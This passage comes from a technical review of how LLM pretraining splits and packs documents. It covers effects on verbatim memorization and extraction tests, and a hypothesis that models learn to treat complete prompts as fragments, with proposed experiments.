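| 8 | 0.191 | 0.179 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.184 | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.181 | 1.01 | 3.6 |

At 128 repetitions, overlap fell from 0.97 to 0.18, the level of unrelated text. Even after 256 repetitions, a 3,000-token prompt gave an overlap of only 0.19.

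The model still learned something about the displaced passages. Perplexity fell from 82 after one repetition to under 4 after 128, so the true continuation became much more probable even though the model didn't reproduce it. Xu and colleagues only tested the most likely continuation, and they offer no guarantee against a determined attacker. A stricter test would also put 4,000 tokens of other text before the prompt, which would recreate the conditions of training.

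The method may also depend on the attention mask. If the pipeline treated the inserted text as a separate document, intra-document masking would hide it from the passage. The passage would then be at the start of its own context again, and the protection might disappear.

Changing the loss is another option. The Goldfish loss excludes selected tokens from the training signal, the same ones every time a passage appears, so the model never learns the exact sequence in full. Xu and colleagues left out 2% of tokens, which kept overlap below 0.4 even for the largest model at offset 0. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with this loss. Their overlap on repeated passages stayed at about 0.18, and the passages the models remembered best did not show the sharp decline with offset.

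### Failed recall and repetitive output

When the models in Xu and colleagues' main experiment failed to recall a passage, they often produced repetitive text. For passages it had seen once, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote continuations with a vocabulary diversity (distinct tokens divided by total tokens) of 0.25, compared with about 0.54 for the real continuations. Its diversity also reached about 0.54 once it had seen a passage 128 times, because it was mostly reciting the original. The models also produced repetitive text when the prompt came from later in the window.

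Xu and colleagues suggest that a failure to retrieve memorized text contributes to this degeneration, but two of their results show that failed retrieval isn't enough to cause it. With the displaced passages, recall failed completely, yet the largest model's diversity stayed at about 0.47. A 1-billion-parameter model trained only on books, with 80 passes over the same 10,000 windows, recalled almost nothing at larger offsets, but its text remained coherent. Always choosing the most likely token also tends to make text repetitive, and Xu and colleagues didn't report how other ways of choosing tokens would change the result.

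### Fixed and reshuffled sequences

Text can repeat in training because several documents contain it, or because the pipeline makes several passes over the data. If the pipeline cuts the stream once and reuses the same sequences, a passage has the same offset and follows the same text on every pass. Xu and colleagues' main experiment is close to this setup. If the pipeline reshuffles and repacks the documents for each pass, the offset and the preceding text change. With concatenate-then-split and a window of 8,192 tokens, a given document would then start within the first 64 tokens of the window less than 1% of the time.

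Reshuffling might therefore make verbatim recall harder, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. Their displaced passages always came at the same depth, after randomly chosen text, so the experiment can't show whether the depth, the changing text before the passage or the lack of a boundary token prevented recall.

No study appears to have compared fixed and reshuffled sequences directly. The nearest evidence is from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each, at randomly chosen gaps between documents. The offset and the surrounding text therefore varied from copy to copy, but the models still memorized the inserted texts. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus.

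Moving a text around evidently doesn't prevent memorization, though it might reduce it. The inserted texts in *Hubble* were also much shorter, averaging about 98 tokens, and had an end token on each side. The model could have used that token and the text's opening as cues, which it couldn't do with Xu and colleagues' displaced passages.

Two packing choices could cancel any benefit from reshuffling. Best-fit packing cuts a long document every L tokens from its beginning, so each full piece fills a window and starts at offset 0 on every pass. Intra-document masking hides whatever comes before a document, so a short document effectively starts its own window wherever it is placed. If the offset effect comes from missing opening text, both methods would keep passages where models recall them best. Researchers could test this by repeating the same passages under each packing method and mask,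 with sequences fixed in some runs and reshuffled in others.

### Where extraction tests look

Extraction tests measure how much training text a model will reproduce. Xu and colleagues found that nearly all earlier studies took their prompts from the beginning of documents. Such tests can find little memorization even when later passages are easy to extract. For example, *Moby-Dick* fills 35 windows of 8,192 tokens, so at least 34 windows begin somewhere inside the book. If a model recalls text best from the start of a window, a prompt from the book's first page tests at most one of these starting points. With concatenate-then-split, it usually tests none of them, because the first page usually lands in the middle of a window.

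Test prompts also usually stand alone, while in real use a prompt often follows instructions or other documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of preceding text on three instruction-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2). They prompted the models with the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of 50,000 random passages of web text. They calculated the probability of the exact next 32 tokens with nothing before the prompt, with a related document before it, and with an unrelated one.

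They counted a passage as extractable if the logarithm of this probability was above −16, or about one chance in 9 million. An attacker could extract such a passage by sampling millions of outputs. Xu and colleagues' displaced passages had a perplexity of 3.6 after 128 repetitions, which would give a log probability of about −41 for 32 tokens, far below the threshold.

Most extractable passages remained extractable in all three conditions, especially with longer prompts. Adding a document before the prompt mainly affected passages near the extraction threshold. More of them fell below the threshold than rose above it, but some became extractable only when other text came first, so a test with isolated prompts would miss them. With 128-token prompts, an unrelated document typically changed the log-probability by less than 0.2.

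These results are consistent with the offset effect because Satvaty and colleagues added text before a prompt, while Xu and colleagues removed text that had come before it in training. A model can apparently reproduce a passage even when an unrelated document precedes the prompt, as long as the prompt contains enough of the original passage. Prompt format had a larger effect than the added text. Putting the passage inside a chat template, so that the model had to continue it as an assistant's reply, substantially lowered measured memorization in all three models.

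## What models learn about earlier text they cannot see

A model that trains on cut documents gets a lot of practice at continuing text whose beginning is missing. It may therefore learn to treat any text as if something came before it, even a prompt that is complete. This hypothesis has four premises:

1. Many training windows begin in the middle of a document.
2. Often no token marks these windows as different from windows that begin where a document does.
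3. The loss then rewards predictions that average over what the missing text might have been.
4. The habit carries over to use, when there may be no missing text.

There is good evidence that some training windows start partway through a document and that models average over what the missing text might have said. Some pipelines may mark the missing text, while others may not. The evidence that this averaging behavior carries over is indirect.

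### How often context is missing

In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) delete the earlier part of a text and record how a model's predictions change. They argue that this is a fair test because concatenate-then-split pretraining has trained models to handle text that starts anywhere in a document.

With that method, almost every window starts partway through a document. RefinedWeb documents average about 530 tokens, so only about one cut in 530 falls exactly between two documents. Best-fit packing produces far fewer such windows because it splits only documents longer than a window. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) start every sequence with a new document, discarding some text to do so. They report that this improved scores in preliminary experiments but give no figures.

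Long-context extension changes little here, because it covers only a small share of pretraining.

A prompt starts with an empty context, and the attention mask affects how often training text that starts the same way is a fragment. An 8,192-token window of RefinedWeb holds about 15 document openings, plus one fragment at the front. With intra-document masking, all of these start with an empty context, and only about 6% are fragments. In a 2,048-token window, the share is about 21%. With causal masking, only the text at the front of the window starts with an empty context, and it is nearly always a fragment. Models trained with causal masking should therefore be more prone to treat a prompt as if earlier text were missing, unless a start token distinguishes prompts from fragments.

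### What marks a missing beginning

Peng and colleagues note that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. If the token appeared only before whole documents in training, its presence indicates a document's true beginning and its absence indicates a fragment. If it appeared at the front of every window, it does not distinguish between the two.

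*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), a report on a Slovenian model, describes an unintended effect of the training framework, which splits any document that runs past the end of a sequence. The next sequence then begins with too little context and no start token, and Gemma models perform much worse without that token. The developers therefore split long documents themselves, at the ends of sentences, paragraphs or sections, and packed the pieces so that the framework had nothing left to split. But if the later pieces also get a start token, the token no longer shows where the document began.

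Text can reveal that it was cut, for example when a window opens in the middle of a sentence. Cutting at other points loses very little. In *Right Reset*, Vegeto (2026) removed everything before a chosen point and measured how much this changed a model's processing of the next two dozen tokens. In all six models tested, Vegeto could choose cuts that disturbed the predictions much less than cuts at other candidate points. A pipeline could in principle cut only at such points, but the method processed just 176 tokens per second on a laptop chip.

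### Averaging over hidden text

Let h stand for a possible version of the missing text. The probability of the next token, given only the visible text, is

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{visible})=\sum_h p(h\mid\text{visible})\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{visible},h).$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals this sum. The model only has to give the next token the right total probability, without listing the possible earlier texts.

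Suppose a window opens with "The council rejected it again on Tuesday." Judging by similar articles, there is a 60% chance that "it" was a budget and a 40% chance that it was a building permit. If the next sentence begins with "The budget" 20% of the time in the first case and never in the second, the correct probability of "The budget" is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 12%. A model that samples from these probabilities will write "The budget" about one time in eight, as if the text had already mentioned one. This is a good prediction for a news fragment, but the budget would be made up if a user had typed the sentence as a complete prompt.

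*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical and experimental support for this account of what the loss rewards. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes, for which they could calculate the lowest achievable loss at each position. The models' losses converged to these values during training.

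One process produces zeros and ones, with an even number of ones between any two zeros. If a sequence opens with ones, a model can't determine whether a zero is allowed next, because that depends on how many ones came before the visible text. After the first zero, the model only has to count the ones since the most recent zero. The best possible loss therefore falls with position, because the visible text becomes more likely to include a zero, after which the hidden text is no longer needed.

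In real text, some words depend on more distant context than others. Cífka and Liutkus measured this in GPT-2 and GPT-J on eight documents. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss leveled off with 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but they kept getting easier as the context grew, and after 162 tokens they were easier to predict than common nouns, probably because a text often introduces a name once and then repeats it.

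### The toy process

Ding and colleagues use a simple process to show how training on cut sequences can harm predictions on whole ones. A fair coin sets the first bit. Each later bit copies the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value. Model A trains on whole sequences, while Model B trains on sequences with the first bit cut off. Both have unlimited data, learn their training sequences perfectly, and are tested on whole sequences.

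Take p = 0.9, and suppose the first bit is 1. Model A predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability 0.9, which is correct. Its expected loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.

Model B learned from sequences in which every visible bit was a copy of a hidden one. From the visible 1, it infers a hidden 1 with probability 0.9 and a hidden 0 with probability 0.1. The formula above then gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 as the probability that the next bit is 1. The expected loss is

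$$-0.9\ln 0.82-0.1\ln 0.18=0.350 \text{ nats}.$$

Model B's prediction would be right for a cut sequence but is wrong here because nothing was cut. The table, calculated from Ding and colleagues' formula, shows how much higher model B's loss is than model A's as more bits become visible.

| Visible bits | Extra loss, p = 0.9 | Extra loss, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0129 |
| 2 | 0.0373 | 0.0127 |
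| 3 | 0.0169 | 0.0124 |
| 4 | 0.0117 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0103 |

At p = 0.9, the gap first grows because the second bit sometimes differs from the first. When it does, model B gives both bits equal weight and predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability, although only the first bit matters. As more bits appear, most of them match the first, so model B reaches nearly the same prediction as model A.

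At p = 0.6, the gap starts smaller because the first bit gives less information about the others, but it lasts longer because each new bit is also weak evidence about the first. After ten bits, about 80% of the extra loss remains, compared with less than 2% at p = 0.9. Ding and colleagues compare this to ordinary text, where a cut does little lasting harm if the remaining text soon repeats the missing information, and more if the remaining text contains only vague hints of it.

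The toy process guarantees that the habit carries over, because model B never trains on the first bit together with the others, but real models also train on many whole documents. If a token marked which sequences were whole, a model could in principle learn both predictions and use the right one each time.

### Source labels and what happens without them

Metadata conditioning supplies some of the missing information by putting a label before each document, such as the domain name of its source website. Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models this way on 160 billion tokens, computing the loss on the documents but not the labels. The table shows average scores on ten common tests, with no labels in the prompts.

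| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels on all documents | 50.3 |
| Labels on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Labels for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

The last method matched a model trained on 50% more text without labels. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters gained 0.2 to 1.0 points.

The drop to 50.3 is the closest available evidence that a habit from training carries over to use. A model that always had a label during training did worse without one, much as Barbero and colleagues' models failed without their fixed start token. Most of the drop came from CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, where it fell from 42.7 to 28.8. None of the other eight scores changed by more than 6 points. But this model was missing information it had always had in training, while the hypothesis concerns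 the reverse case, in which a model trained on fragments gets a complete prompt.

Labels don't need to be meaningful. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the model apparently only needed to learn which documents belonged together. Labels that covered too many documents helped less. Using only the last part of the domain, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained labels sped up training. Combining a web address with a fine-grained quality score sped up early learning further but gave no extra benefit by the end of training.

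Labels may also help mark boundaries. Blocking attention between documents raised Gao and colleagues' average by 0.7 points without labels, but by only 0.1 with them. Each figure comes from a single run.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to adding metadata labels to training text. They generated artificial text from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training samples had labels that revealed some or all of these choices. They then gave the models the start of a sequence without labels and checked whether the completed sequence was grammatical.

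| Prompt length in tokens | No labels | Three choices labeled | All five labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

To continue a sequence correctly, a model has to work out which grammar produced it. Higuchi and colleagues describe this using the same kind of sum as above, with the grammar as the hidden variable. A model trained with labels could often get the grammar from them, and it was worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt than a model trained without labels, which always had to infer it from the text. With longer prompts, this disadvantage disappeared, and partial labels were slightly better than none. Gao and colleagues' main tests included five worked examples in each prompt, which may be why they saw a benefit.

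The difference again did not show up in average loss. When the models were tested without labels, their losses differed by no more than 0.0005 at any position measured, even where their ability to complete a sequence differed greatly.

A label at the start of a document doesn't help with a later piece unless the pipeline repeats it there. Even then, the label identifies the source but not what came earlier in the text. Search systems that split documents into chunks have the same problem. *ConTra* (2026) trains a model to write a short introduction to each chunk that supplies the missing context from its source document. During training, another model checks whether the source supports the added information.

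A pretraining pipeline could do the same for windows that begin midway through a document, but the computation required would be an obstacle. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a language model to write just a two- or three-word topic for each document took about as much computing time as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

### Reasons the habit might not matter

Many documents start midway even when no pipeline has cut them. A forum reply may answer a post on an earlier page, and a web page may hold only the twelfth chapter of a story. Gao and colleagues list the most common sources in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. Physics Forums, Mumsnet and Reddit together supply about 0.25% of its documents, and a fan fiction site another 0.15%. These shares are small, but they cover only four sites. A model trained without any cuts would still have to predict text with missing context, so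 cuts can explain only part of how models learn to do this.

A start token could also prevent the habit from carrying over. If the token appeared only at the true beginnings of documents during training, the model should treat a prompt that starts with it as complete. This can't help models that have no such token or that saw it at the front of every window.

Later training might also override the habit. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training without labels for the last 10% of the run removed the model's dependence on them. Instruction training usually presents conversations from their first message, in a format that ordinary web pages don't have, so a model could learn that text in this format is complete. Gao and colleagues didn't study what happens after instruction training. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for models that have had only pretraining, and for uses such as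 code completion, where prompts look much like ordinary training text.

### Three behaviors to keep apart

Training on fragments could affect a model in three ways, and only two of them are harmful.

Usefully, the model gets better at inferring missing context. Someone who pastes the middle of a contract into a prompt benefits if the model can work out what kind of contract it is. Higuchi and colleagues found evidence that withholding information during training develops this skill, at least in artificial grammars. Riechers and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to make such inferences almost as well as possible. Neither study tested whether cutting real documents helps.

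A model might also refer to things that the text never introduced, as in the budget example. This follows from the formula, because a model trained on fragments should reproduce their references to missing text. The best evidence that cutting documents contributes to this behavior is the undefined names in programs generated by Ding and colleagues' models, although the attention mask differed too. *EpiK-Eval* is less relevant because its models made their errors while reciting stories from memory.

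Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested for this behavior in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The sentence "It has a red collar" makes sense after "John owns a dog" but not after "John doesn't own a dog". The models' probabilities reflected this difference for almost all items of this kind. The models performed at about chance when the contrast was between "I know that" and "I doubt that". They were also unreliable when a sentence mentioned two things but said that only one existed.

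These models are old, but *LIEDER* (2024) tested more recent ones. It found that they handled most conditions for referring back to something correctly, but had difficulty with the fact that a phrase such as "a dog" normally introduces a new dog. Neither study varied how the training text was cut, so these errors may have causes other than truncation.

Finally, a model might ignore context that is present. The formula doesn't predict this when the relevant text is visible and the model detects that nothing is missing. The toy process produces a mild form of it, since model B gives the first bit too little weight. Ding and colleagues' context-following tests measure this behavior most directly, and removing unnecessary cuts improved those scores even when the mask stayed the same. But a model could also improve on these tests because it got more training in using earlier text, even if it had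 never learned to act as if some was missing.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. A good test would use the same documents, cut at the same places, to train three versions of a model:

- one with no special token at the front of its windows
- one with a "continued" token at the front of every window that begins midway, and a "beginning" token before every true beginning
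- one with a single token at the front of every window, whether or not it begins midway

The last version is needed because a token at the front of the window can change a model's attention sink even if it carries no information about missing text. Bavarian and colleagues' fill-in-the-middle method is a precedent for marking parts of documents. Training should exclude the new tokens from the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with their labels, so that the model isn't trained to predict where cuts fall. Each version would need several training runs, with both causal and intra-document masking.

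The researchers would then give the models complete short prompts, such as the opening of a story or a program, and count how often the continuations refer to something that isn't there. For code, a program can check for undefined names. For ordinary text, Schuster and Linzen's method avoids having to judge long continuations by hand. It compares the probability of a sentence R that refers back to something with that of a neutral sentence N:

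$$\frac{P(R\mid c)}{P(R\mid c)+P(N\mid c)}.$$

This ratio should be high when the context c has introduced the thing referred to and low when it hasn't. The neutral sentence controls for differences between contexts that are unrelated to the reference.

If the hypothesis is right, the model with separate tokens should make fewer unsupported references than the other two when its prompt starts with the "beginning" token. Changing only that token to "continued" should increase the number. If all three models make about the same number, either the text already reveals which windows are fragments or the habit doesn't carry over. Real documents also refer to things they haven't introduced, so the count in held-out documents would be a baseline.

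The researchers could use the same models to test whether the marker does any harm. They could ask the models to identify the source or subject of short fragments, with and without the "continued" token, to see whether the model trained with the marker has become worse at inferring missing context. They could also run context-following tests, then repeat everything after instruction training to see whether any difference lasts.
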